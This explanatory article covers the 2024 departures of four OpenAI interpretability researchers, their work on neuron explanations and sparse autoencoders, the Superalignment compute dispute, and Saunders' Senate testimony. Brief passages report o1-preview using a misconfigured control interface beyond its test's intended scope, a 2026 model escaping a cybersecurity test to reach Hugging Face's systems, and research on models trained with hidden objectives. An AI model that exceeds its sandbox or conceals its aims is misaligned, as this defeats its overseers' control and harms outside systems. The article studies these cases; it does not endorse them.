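# The 2024 departures of Sutskever, Leike, Wu and Saunders from OpenAI, and their effect on its interpretability research

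## What the four did in OpenAI's interpretability research

Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike, Jeffrey Wu and William Saunders worked on interpretability at OpenAI, and all four left during 2024. Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations. A neural network is made up of many simple units called neurons, and each neuron takes on a number, its activation, for every piece of text the network processes. Researchers can read all of these numbers but usually cannot say what a given one stands for, because nothing in training pushes a network towards an arrangement that people can follow. They try to work it out because a model's answers may not show how it reached them. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a 2023 OpenAI paper, gave biased shortcuts and deception as examples of problems that might be hard to detect from outputs.

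Sutskever was a cofounder and the chief scientist of OpenAI. Leike came from the AI company DeepMind in early 2021 and became head of alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Wu and Sutskever had both co-written the 2019 paper on GPT-2, the language model whose neurons the group would later study. Saunders joined the alignment team in 2021. By his own account, he started on scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people judge AI work too difficult for them to check unaided, in a group that used language models to find other models' mistakes. He then moved to interpretability.

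In July 2023, the half of the alignment team that worked on future problems became the core of a new Superalignment team, co-led by Sutskever and Leike. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the team four years to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured to date. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then use many copies of it to do most of the remaining work. This would only help if the system was trustworthy, so OpenAI wanted to use interpretability to search automatically for "problematic internals", alongside tests of behaviour.

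Leike explained the thinking that month in an interview, *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). He described interpretability as a validation method that can give independent evidence on whether a model is honest or only pretending to be, because the model has not been trained to pass the check. He called interpretability "neither necessary, nor sufficient", since researchers might well solve alignment from behaviour alone, and since he had no good explanation of how fully understanding a model's internals would solve it. But he thought it would be crazy not to try, given that researchers can read everything inside these systems exactly and change any value at will. He conceded that the field had no "slam dunk" results on language models yet. His example of a really good result was learning something nobody knew about a reward model (the model that supplies the training signal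 for a chatbot) of GPT-4's size.

### Explaining neurons with GPT-4

The first of the group's three main publications came out in May 2023, two months before OpenAI formed the Superalignment team. Until then, people had worked out what neurons do by looking at them one at a time, which is impractical for a network with billions of parameters. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at OpenAI, had the idea of automating this work with GPT-4, then the company's newest model.

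The method has three steps. First, GPT-4 receives text excerpts in which every token (a word or piece of a word) is labeled with the neuron's activation, and it writes a short explanation, such as "years between 2000 and 2003". In the second step, called simulation, GPT-4 receives the explanation and some text without the activations, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The third step scores the explanation by the correlation between the predicted activations and the real ones. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly, and a score near 0 means that the explanation doesn't help predict the neuron's activations.

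The simulation and scoring steps were Saunders' work. The paper (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which has the same title as the announcement, includes an unusually detailed contribution statement. Saunders devised and implemented the initial scoring method, set up the first version of the code with Cammarata, and built the explanation pipeline with Steven Bills. Wu wrote the infrastructure for ablation (switching off part of the network to see what changes) and ran experiments on how explanation scores vary with a model's training time and activation function. Saunders and Wu led and managed the project, and Leike and Wu were line managers of people on it. Sutskever's documented part is smaller. He is an author, and the statement lists him with Leike, Cammarata and Saunders as someone whose ideas influenced the project's direction.

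The team ran the method on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. In its announcement, OpenAI counted a little over 1,000 explanations that scored 0.8 or more. An outside group later counted about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly and that GPT-4 did worse than human explainers. Most of the well-explained neurons were also not very interesting. OpenAI was hopeful because scores went up when a more capable model wrote the explanations.

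In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked whether the few explanations with good scores were accurate. They drew 300 at random from those that had scored at least 0.8 and tested them in two ways.

Huang and colleagues first measured precision and recall. Precision is the share of the texts matching an explanation on which the neuron activates, and recall is the share of the neuron's activations that the explanation covers. Even in this top group, precision averaged only 0.64 and recall 0.50. They counted any activation above zero, whereas OpenAI's claim concerned only each neuron's strongest activations. This somewhat stricter test may account for part of the low recall, but not for the low precision.

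The precision problem comes from how the score samples text. It used ten excerpts per neuron, five with the highest activations and five at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" and an explanation that reads "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation covers is wrong. The score can only register the mistake if "2001" turns up in one of the five random excerpts, and if a share $p$ of all excerpts contains it, the chance of that is

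$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p.$$

When "2001" appears in one excerpt out of a thousand, the mistake goes unnoticed about 99.5% of the time, and the explanation can get a perfect score.

In their other test, a causal one, they gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the activation of a supposed "years" neuron with the one it had for a different year. If the neuron represented the year, the answer should have changed accordingly. They found no evidence that the neurons had the causal role the explanations gave them. This is limited evidence against the explanations, because a concept spread over many neurons would survive a change to any single one, and Leike was saying at about the same time that individual neurons are "not quite the right thing to interpret". But it does mean that nobody could use the explanations to decide which neurons to edit.

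OpenAI's own researchers already knew that explanations could be too broad. According to the 2023 contribution statement, Leo Gao found a "don't stop" neuron and was the first to notice the general problem. He returned to it a year later as lead author of *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024). The neuron activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", yet an explanation that covers every instance of "stop" gets a high score. Gao and colleagues added that the problem gets worse as researchers find rarer and more specific features (patterns in a model's activations that correspond to recognisable concepts). In July 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, proposed cheaper tests in which a model identifies which excerpts in a mixed set activate the feature. It found that these tests also favoured recall, because randomly chosen excerpts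 rarely expose an explanation that is too broad.

### The Transformer Debugger

Even a perfect neuron explanation would have described only the input text that activates the neuron, not the neuron's effect on the rest of the model. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might cause the model to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. To find out which, a researcher has to trace the signal through the network and find the circuit, the small set of connected parts that together carry out the task.

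In March 2024 the Superalignment team released the Transformer Debugger, a tool for investigating why small language models behave as they do. (A transformer is the type of network behind nearly all language models.) Mossing, Bills and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Transformer Debugger* that it could answer questions such as why the model outputs one token rather than another for a given prompt, or why an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, attends to a particular word. They demonstrated it on a standard exercise in the field, which is to find the parts of a model responsible for how it completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Even the smallest GPT-2 model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John".

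The researcher starts with the prompt and the two competing tokens. The tool picks out the components that contribute most to one token scoring higher than the other. Gao and colleagues, who later borrowed the technique, describe working backwards from the difference between the two scores to each component, then ranking components by their activation multiplied by that activation's effect on the difference. The tool then shows a machine-written explanation of what activates each component, using the method of 2023, and traces the connections between them. The researcher can then switch a component off, run the model again and see whether "Mary" still scores higher. None of this required writing code. Leike described the tool as a quick and easy way "to discover circuits manually", as quoted in InfoQ's *OpenAI Releases Transformer Debugger tool* (2024).

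A year earlier OpenAI had wanted to find and explain whole circuits automatically, whereas the debugger helped a person do this faster by hand. InfoQ presented the release as a significant step towards transparent and accountable AI, which seems generous, since the bundled inference library covered GPT-2 models, which were five years old by then. The tool was also limited by the weaknesses of the explanations it displayed. But its ablation step gave users a causal check that the neuron explanations had lacked, which they could use immediately on any explanation that looked suspicious.

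Saunders has written that he was promoted to manage a team of four after refining Cammarata's idea into the neuron-explanation method. He says the team tried to understand features in context, and that this work led to the debugger. The public record is consistent with his account but does not confirm it. Mossing and colleagues list eleven contributors, including Saunders, Wu and Leike but not Sutskever, without saying who managed whom. Saunders had resigned in February, some weeks before the debugger was released.

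### Sparse autoencoders on GPT-4

The debugger used the units of sparse autoencoders as well as neurons, and sparse autoencoders became the subject of the group's largest project. Leike had told Filan that neurons are hard to interpret because a network uses a single neuron for many concepts and spreads each concept over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to undo this mixing. It learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units out of very many. Researchers hope that each unit, called a latent, will represent one feature.

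Earlier versions trained the autoencoder on two demands at once: rebuild the activations accurately, and keep the latents small. The second demand, a penalty on the sum of the latents' values, was there to make most of them zero. It also had the side effect of shrinking the ones that should have been large, and somebody had to tune its strength by hand. Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty and fixed the number of active latents directly, a technique from 2013 that their colleague Gabriel Goh suggested. If $x$ is the list of activations from the model, the autoencoder computes

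$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ are tables of learned weights, $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned offset, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets all others to zero. The main training loss is just the squared error of the rebuilt activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2.$$

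A toy case with six latents and $k=2$ shows how it works. Let the model's activations be $x=(3.1,\ 1.8,\ 0.4)$, with the offset at zero, and suppose the encoder produces the six values

$$(0.3,\ 3.0,\ -0.5,\ 1.0,\ 2.0,\ 0.1).$$

TopK keeps the second and fifth latents, so $z=(0,\ 3.0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 2.0,\ 0)$. Each latent has its own direction in the decoder. If the second latent's direction is $(1,0,0)$ and the fifth's is $(0,1,0)$, the rebuilt activations are $\hat{x}=(3.0,\ 2.0,\ 0)$ and the loss is $0.1^2+0.2^2+0.4^2=0.21$. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss over billions of tokens. The older design would have left all five positive latents on and added a penalty proportional to their sum, 6.4, which the autoencoder could reduce by making the 3.0 and the 2.0 smaller than they should be.

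Gao and colleagues trained their largest autoencoder, with 16 million latents, for 40 billion tokens on activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. Autoencoders this large tend to have many dead latents, which stop activating and waste computing power. Only 12 million of the 34 million latents in an autoencoder trained at Anthropic stayed alive, and in OpenAI's own trials up to 90% died without countermeasures. Gao and colleagues cut the share to 7% in their largest autoencoder by starting each latent with matching encoder and decoder directions and adding a loss term that trained dead latents to predict the error left by the live ones.

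The autoencoder's 16 million latents missed much of what GPT-4 was doing. The team replaced GPT-4's real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how well the model then predicted text. It did as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. By the measure used in earlier papers, the same autoencoder recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's performance. But that measure makes even a poor reconstruction look excellent, because its baseline is a model with the activations set to zero, which can barely predict anything. To its credit, the team chose the less favorable measure.

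There are other reasons not to treat the 16 million latents as 16 million discovered concepts. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) described features as patterns "we hope are human interpretable". Some latents responded to the same concept in several languages, or to a specialized one such as algebraic rings, a topic in university mathematics. But Gao and colleagues wrote that a large fraction of the activations they sampled at random, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning. They lacked the resources to measure precision with GPT-4 as the judge, so they used a less demanding method that captures only simple word patterns. They also found that larger models need larger autoencoders to reach the same accuracy, and they did not have enough compute to train their largest one until it stopped improving.

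The appendix on contributions credits Gao with the training code, the systems engineering and most of the experiments on scaling and design. Wu managed the project's core researchers, wrote the website code for the public visualizer and studied what happens when single latents are switched off. In GPT-2 small, removing one latent disturbed the predictions for an effective 10 to 14% of possible tokens, compared with 60% for removing one raw channel of the model. This suggests that latents are closer to separate working parts than raw channels are. Wu also looked at the latents that activate most often, and the top two tracked how far into the text the model was. He and Cathy Yeh searched for features relevant to safety, and the team found that forcing a "profanity" latent in GPT-2 to negative values made the model swear much less.

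Leike and Sutskever are both authors, but the appendix says only that they "managed and led the Superalignment team", and the paper doesn't attribute any experiment or method to either of them. Saunders is not an author, but he appears in the acknowledgments for discussions and for an early version of the visualizer.

The paper came out on 6 June 2024. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out the same day that two of its nine authors had left OpenAI within the past month (Willison, in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*). Gao and his co-authors thanked Leike and Sutskever for creating the research environment that made the work possible, and another colleague, David Farhi, for supporting it "after their departure".

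## The resignations of 2024: dates, reasons and destinations

Saunders was the first of the four to leave. In *William S's Shortform*, posted on LessWrong, a forum where many people in AI safety write, he summarized his three years at OpenAI in a paragraph and said he had resigned on 15 February 2024. He gave no reason there, and according to *OpenAI Exodus*, a blog post about the safety staff who had left, he answered "no comment" when asked why he quit. Several commenters on his post suspected that a secret agreement was keeping him quiet, and one suggested that he and others might simply have left over office politics.

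Saunders explained his resignation in July on a podcast hosted by Alex Kantrowitz. He said he had sometimes asked himself whether OpenAI was on a path more like the Apollo program or the Titanic, and that he "really didn't want to end up working for the Titanic of AI" (Tangermann, in *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*). The Titanic carried too few lifeboats and had been called unsinkable, while Apollo 13 had enough redundancy to bring its crew home after things went badly wrong. He accused OpenAI of putting "newer, shinier products" first. When Business Insider objected that the Apollo program had safety failures too, he replied that nobody can develop such a technology with zero risk, but that he wanted the company to take "all possible reasonable steps". In September he told the US Senate that he had lost faith in OpenAI's decisions about AGI (artificial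 general intelligence, which the company defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work). His complaint was about how careful the company was as a whole, and in the remarks that Tangermann quotes, he did not connect it to the interpretability work he had been managing.

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May, after almost a decade at OpenAI. He called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and was confident that it would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial" (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*). He endorsed the chief executive, Sam Altman, Altman's closest colleagues, and Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. He wrote that he was leaving for something personal to him that he would reveal later.

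Six months earlier, in November 2023, Sutskever had voted as a member of OpenAI's board to fire Altman, and had given him the news himself. After the staff rebelled, Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the firing and signed the employees' letter demanding Altman's return. Altman came back within days. Leike's and Saunders' names are missing from the fullest public copy of the letter, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Staffers Responsible for Safety Are Jumping Ship*. But that copy has 702 signatures and the final letter had 738, so the two may have signed late or not at all.

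Sutskever lost his board seat and never returned to work. Some reports said he co-led the Superalignment team remotely. People familiar with the team denied this to Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*), saying he had no access to its work and no role in directing it after Thanksgiving 2023. If they are right, the team had been without one of its two leaders for almost six months when he resigned.

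He has since said more under oath, in the lawsuit that Elon Musk, another OpenAI cofounder, brought against Altman and the company. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, CTech reported, Sutskever said that he had left because he "had a big new vision" which "felt more suitable for a new company". This was much the same reason he had given in 2024. At the trial in May 2026, he testified that he had spent a year gathering proof of Altman's alleged dishonesty. The resulting document was 52 pages long. According to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he told the court that the way Altman behaved would get in the way of any "grand goal", safe AGI among them. This testimony is hard to reconcile with his endorsement of Altman in his farewell.

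Leike followed Sutskever within hours, with a post that read "I resigned". Kahn dates the resignation to the Friday of that week, but Hetzner had already reported the post on Wednesday morning. Leike explained his reasons in a series of posts on X on Friday 17 May. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities, and that they had finally reached a breaking point. He said that "safety culture and processes" had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and the headline of Goldman and Kahn (2024), *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, quoted the last two words. He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for computing power, which made its research harder and harder.

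OpenAI then dissolved the Superalignment team, ten months after announcing it, and told the roughly 25 remaining members that they would move to other parts of the company. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike on X. They thanked him for his work and agreed that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work as each new model raised the stakes. Kahn took the rest of their reply to mean that OpenAI would focus on testing the models it was developing, and less on theoretical approaches to making future ones safe. The Superalignment team had existed to prepare for those future models, so on his reading OpenAI was moving away from the kind of work Leike had been hired to lead. Altman and Brockman did not address Leike's complaint about compute.

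OpenAI said it had folded the researchers into its broader research arm. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was more sympathetic than most, though he thought critics had good reason to be skeptical. The arrangement has some merit, since safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model may see it earlier and have more influence on it. The obvious drawback is that nobody senior is left whose job is to fight for long-term work when budgets are tight. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, said that some of the team's former members moved to groups where they could continue similar projects.

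Wu's exit is the least documented of the four. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 26 August 2024) lists him among the people who left after Sutskever and Leike, but gives no date or reason. He was probably still at OpenAI when the sparse autoencoder paper came out on 6 June, because Simon Willison counted only two recent leavers among its nine authors that day. He therefore probably left between early June and late August. Kokotajlo, Goldman's main source, suspected that the people on the list shared his worry that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it. But he also said he could not speak to everyone's reasons for resigning, so there is too little evidence to attribute a motive to Wu. A spokesperson told Goldman that OpenAI was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

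The explanations that Saunders, Sutskever and Leike gave do not show that they left because of interpretability. Leike's comes closest, since he cited a shortage of compute, which would have affected his team's interpretability work along with everything else it did.

### The promised 20% of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised the Superalignment team 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", spread over four years. In May 2024, days after OpenAI dissolved the team, Kahn reported that the company had never kept this promise. Half a dozen sources familiar with the team's work told him that the team never received a special allocation and instead got far less than 20% from the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter.

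Researchers at OpenAI could also ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for projects that came up between the quarterly meetings. Kahn's sources said the leadership routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions. A member of the team had separately told TechCrunch that the company often denied the team's requests and that this blocked its work, according to *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a forum post that collected the coverage.

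It is hard to decide what would have counted as keeping the promise. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. If the company had 1,000 chips in July 2023, the promise could mean 200 chips for the team in each of the four years, or 50 chips (5%) a year, which adds up to 20% by the end. The source even thought it could mean 1% or 2% for each of the first three years, or 10 to 20 chips, with the remaining 140 to 170 in the fourth. A team with 20 chips in May 2024 would have been far short under the first reading but on schedule under the last.

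All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never got close to 20% of the July 2023 compute, but that alone rules out only the most generous reading of the pledge. The phrase "secured to date" also fixed the total in July 2023. If OpenAI had doubled its stock of chips by the following summer, a fifth of the old total would have been a tenth of the new one, so the team's share could have shrunk even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full.

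Still, the back-loaded reading is not a very convincing defense. It would have let OpenAI give the team almost nothing for three years while advertising the 20% as a sign of how seriously it took the problem. The company also dissolved the team in the first of the four years. It could have spent the rest of the compute on similar work elsewhere, but then one would expect it to have said so when journalists asked.

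Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five of them backed Leike's account and said that access to compute got worse after the fight over Altman in November 2023. They thought Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said that the shortage was unrelated to that fight and had existed from the beginning. Both may be true, since the team could have been short of compute from the start and then lost the one person able to get more. The sources spoke anonymously and were presumably sympathetic to the team. But six sources with consistent details, Leike's signed statement and the separate report in TechCrunch make a fairly strong case that OpenAI refused the team compute it asked for. The case that OpenAI broke a specific commitment is weaker, because the commitment was vague.

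It is harder to say how much the compute shortage affected interpretability. One source told Kahn that it had held back the team's "more ambitious ideas", without saying which. Gao and colleagues ran short of compute for both training and evaluation while working on their sparse autoencoder paper, which fits Leike's complaint. However, they did not attribute this to a refusal by management, and researchers with generous budgets also run out of compute.

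Sutskever testified at the 2026 trial that the team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", as WIRED reported in *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. If the refusals happened as Kahn's sources described, his testimony makes them look worse, but it isn't evidence of how many chips the team had.

### The non-disparagement agreement

Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because some feared losing their jobs and others feared losing vested equity, meaning equity they had already earned. In the same week as Leike's posts, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticize the company. Such agreements are not unusual in Silicon Valley, but this one lasted for life, and even acknowledging its existence was a violation. An employee who refused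 to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all of their vested equity.

Equity for OpenAI staff usually meant profit participation units, which give the holder a contractual right to a share of future profits but no ownership of the company. Piper wrote that an employee's holding was likely worth millions of dollars. One commenter on Saunders' LessWrong post thought Sutskever might have had billions at stake in how he quit and what he then wrote on social media.

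The agreement therefore makes it hard to learn much from what departing employees did not say. Saunders may have said "no comment" because he was under a lifelong gag, or because he preferred not to talk about his former job. Sutskever's praise of Altman could have been sincere, prudent or both. The threat did not silence everybody, though. Leike published his criticism before OpenAI had changed its terms, and Kokotajlo told Vox on the record that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership".

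OpenAI backed down quickly. Altman posted that he had not known about the equity provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. He said the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity, was already rewriting its exit papers, and would change the agreement of any worried former employee who came to him. OpenAI also promised not to take away people's equity in future. Within days it wrote to former employees to release them from their non-disparagement obligations, except where these were mutual. Saunders gave his Titanic interview less than two months later.

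Whether Altman knew about the agreements is still disputed. In April 2025, twelve former employees, including Saunders and Wu, asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots. Leike and Sutskever did not join. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, reported that one of the twelve, Todor Markov, added a declaration calling Altman "a person of low integrity" who had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of the agreements and his involvement in them. Markov's claim calls for some caution because he by then worked at Anthropic, a competitor. But he also held a large part of his savings in OpenAI equity and said he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. OpenAI did not respond directly to the allegation, but told Goldman that its nonprofit would remain and its mission would stay the same.

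The court did not assess these claims, including Markov's. The judge refused the request to file the brief because it contained "factual assertions" and did not help with the legal issues then before her, according to the order quoted in *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The brief is the closest Wu has come to publicly criticizing OpenAI, but it concerns the company's plan to restructure as a for-profit business and doesn't explain why he had left the year before.

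### What they did next

Leike went to Anthropic two weeks after he resigned. He announced on X that he would continue "the superalignment mission" there, with a team working on scalable oversight, automated alignment research and weak-to-strong generalization, the study of how a strong model can learn well from a weaker supervisor. He did not list interpretability, which has a separate team at Anthropic, but the two teams' work overlaps. In 2025 Leike co-wrote, with many others, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a paper in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and then challenged other teams to find it. Some of the teams used sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool. This is close to the role he had given interpretability in 2023, as an independent check on whether a model is honest.

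In June 2024, Sutskever revealed that his project was a company called Safe Superintelligence, which he said would take a "straight shot, with one focus, one goal, and one product". By the time CTech reported on his deposition, the company had raised more than $3 billion and was valued at $32 billion. CTech also described it as secretive, and outsiders can't easily tell whether its research includes interpretability.

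In August 2024 Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote to Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 1047, a bill that would have set safety rules for the most powerful AI models. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the two men wrote that the company's complaints "do not seem in good faith". Saunders later joined METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. METR's *William Saunders* page now lists him as former technical staff.

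Wu kept working on interpretability for at least a while. He co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a January 2025 review of the part of the field that studies the computations inside neural networks. It concludes that the field has made progress but needs better methods and better ways to apply them to specific goals. The research organization FAR.AI lists him as a co-author of the review on its page *Jeff Wu*, but the page doesn't show that he works there.

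## William Saunders' testimony to the Senate

On 17 September 2024, seven months after he resigned, Saunders testified under oath before the US Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. *Oversight of AI* (2024), the committee's record of the hearing, lists Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, as chair, and three other witnesses. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, had sat on OpenAI's board until the fight over Altman in November 2023. Margaret Mitchell had worked on AI ethics at Google, then moved to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. David Evan Harris had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Meta. In the U.S. Senate's *Letter to OpenAI* (2024), sent that summer, a group of senators had already asked the company for information about its safety testing, employment practices and cybersecurity.

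### The three-year forecast

Saunders told the senators it was "plausible that an AGI system could be built in as little as three years" (Saunders, 2024, in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*), which would be September 2027. He used OpenAI's definition of AGI, which he took to mean systems that could act on their own over long periods and do most human jobs.

At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal invited the witnesses to say when AI would be as smart as people. Saunders answered that he had seen "at least a 10% chance" of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years, but that it would probably take longer, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024). He added that many people inside OpenAI talked about similar figures. *AGI system could be built in as little as three years*, The Decoder's news report on the hearing, left out the 10%. The figure matters for judging his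 forecast because if September 2027 passes without such a system, that will be the outcome he thought most likely.

In December 2026, with about nine months to go, AI does not meet OpenAI's definition, but it is much closer than it was in 2024. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The Remote Labor Index tests economically valuable work more directly, by giving agents real paid freelance projects. When researchers introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent did at least as well as a human professional on only 2.5% of the projects. Agents have improved a great deal since then, and Saunders' forecast looks less far-fetched than it may have sounded when he made it.

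Mitchell doubted that the forecast was well defined, saying she did not know what it would mean for an AI system to have human-level intelligence. She also said the pursuit of AGI might be "inherently problematic" because it didn't focus on particular tasks. She preferred models built for specific tasks, which researchers can analyze more rigorously and control more easily. Her doubt about the definition is a good objection to arguing over dates, but it doesn't much weaken Saunders' 10% estimate, which was for dangerous systems, whatever they are called. Toner had "serious concerns" if OpenAI's most aggressive predictions about the pace of research were right, but thought they might well be wrong. Harris thought the date hardly mattered, since people worried about extinction and people worried about deepfakes wanted much the same laws.

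The public debate has since moved in Saunders' direction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the chief executives of frontier AI companies called for a slowdown in development in September 2026. Worry about catastrophe is therefore no longer confined to people who have quit, although this doesn't show that the worry is correct.

### What o1 could do

Saunders' main evidence of rapid progress was o1, a model OpenAI had announced five days earlier. He said it had gone from failing to qualify for a prestigious international programming contest to winning a gold medal, and had done better than he had after years of training for the contest in high school.

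This claim was wrong under the contest's normal rules. OpenAI reported the results in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). It had trained a version of o1 further on programming and tested it on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the normal rules, with ten hours for six problems and at most 50 submissions per problem. The model scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile of human contestants. It passed the gold medal threshold, with 362.14 points, only when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem, 200 times the normal limit.

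The claim came true the following year, when an OpenAI system reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 Olympiad under the 50-submission limit. Only five of the 330 human contestants beat it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*, OpenAI had not trained a model specially for the event.

Saunders was more accurate about biology. He said o1 was the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. The *o1 System Card*, OpenAI's safety report on the model, gives the same finding in nearly the same words. OpenAI rated the risk "medium" on a four-level scale, the highest rating at which its rules allowed a release. Saunders did not mention that OpenAI considered the risk limited because such experts already know a great deal, or that it said the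 model did not enable non-experts, who would lack the necessary laboratory skills.

The reassurance about non-experts was open to question. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a LessWrong post (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), compared o1-preview's score on a multiple-choice test of laboratory knowledge with that of human experts. The final model scored 81%, while experts who could use Google scored about 79%. Answering such questions is much easier than working in a laboratory, so the result doesn't show that o1 could have guided a novice. A clear failure would have been good evidence that it couldn't, but o1-preview did not fail. OpenAI later wrote, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, that it expected upcoming models to reach its "High" level, and that such capabilities might help people with minimal expertise recreate biological threats.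 Saunders made o1 sound more dangerous than OpenAI judged it to be, but the company came to expect the problem he worried about.

He also warned that AGI could conduct cyberattacks on its own. OpenAI rated o1's cybersecurity risk "low", although the model's system card describes an incident from a hacking exercise. The program that o1-preview was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that someone had left open by mistake, and used it to launch a new copy of the program that printed the answer. OpenAI called this behavior benign.

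In July 2026 a much more capable OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, where Mitchell worked when she testified beside Saunders. Fortune's *OpenAI president says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Brockman considered the attack a sign of the times. The attack was not catastrophic, but a model short of AGI carried it out autonomously.

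### Security, resources and release dates

Saunders' accusations about OpenAI's conduct are harder to check, because they rest largely on his word. The most serious was that, for long periods, vulnerabilities would have let him or hundreds of other employees bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He did not say when the vulnerabilities existed, how the theft would have worked, or that anybody had tried it. He was a researcher, not a member of the security staff, but he was testifying under oath about access he himself had.

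OpenAI does not seem to have answered this claim directly. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, while Saunders still worked there, OpenAI had said it was continuing to invest in safeguards against insider threats to its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The day before the hearing, it published *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), which promised more round-the-clock security staff and "expanded internal information segmentation", meaning tighter limits on which employees can access what. Such limits would make sense if Saunders was right, but any growing company might add them, so they do not amount to an admission.

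Saunders said OpenAI's security was weak because the company had a goal called "maintaining research velocity". He said it was reluctant to adopt more secure systems if they made extra work for researchers or slowed them down.

Saunders said that the Superalignment team's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful". He gave no figure, did not mention the promised 20% of computing power, and did not single out interpretability, though he had managed some of that work. His explanation fits Leike, who had complained publicly about compute, better than it fits Sutskever, who gave a new project as his reason for leaving. Saunders had left three months before either of them, so he probably knew about the team's last months from former colleagues.

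Blumenthal then read part of Leike's farewell posts, in which Leike worried that OpenAI was not on course to be ready for its next generation of models. He asked whether the witnesses agreed. Saunders said that Leike had managed him for much of his time at the company and that he respected Leike's judgment. He took the warning to be about models that could help novices make biological weapons or carry out unprecedented cyberattacks. He said OpenAI would have to secure such a model against theft before it knew what the model could do. It would then need a way to release the model safely, although users could still "jailbreak" every existing system, meaning get it to ignore its restrictions. Eventually, OpenAI would have to control models smarter than the people supervising them. Mitchell also agreed with Leike, and said that companies usually exclude their safety staff from critical decisions.

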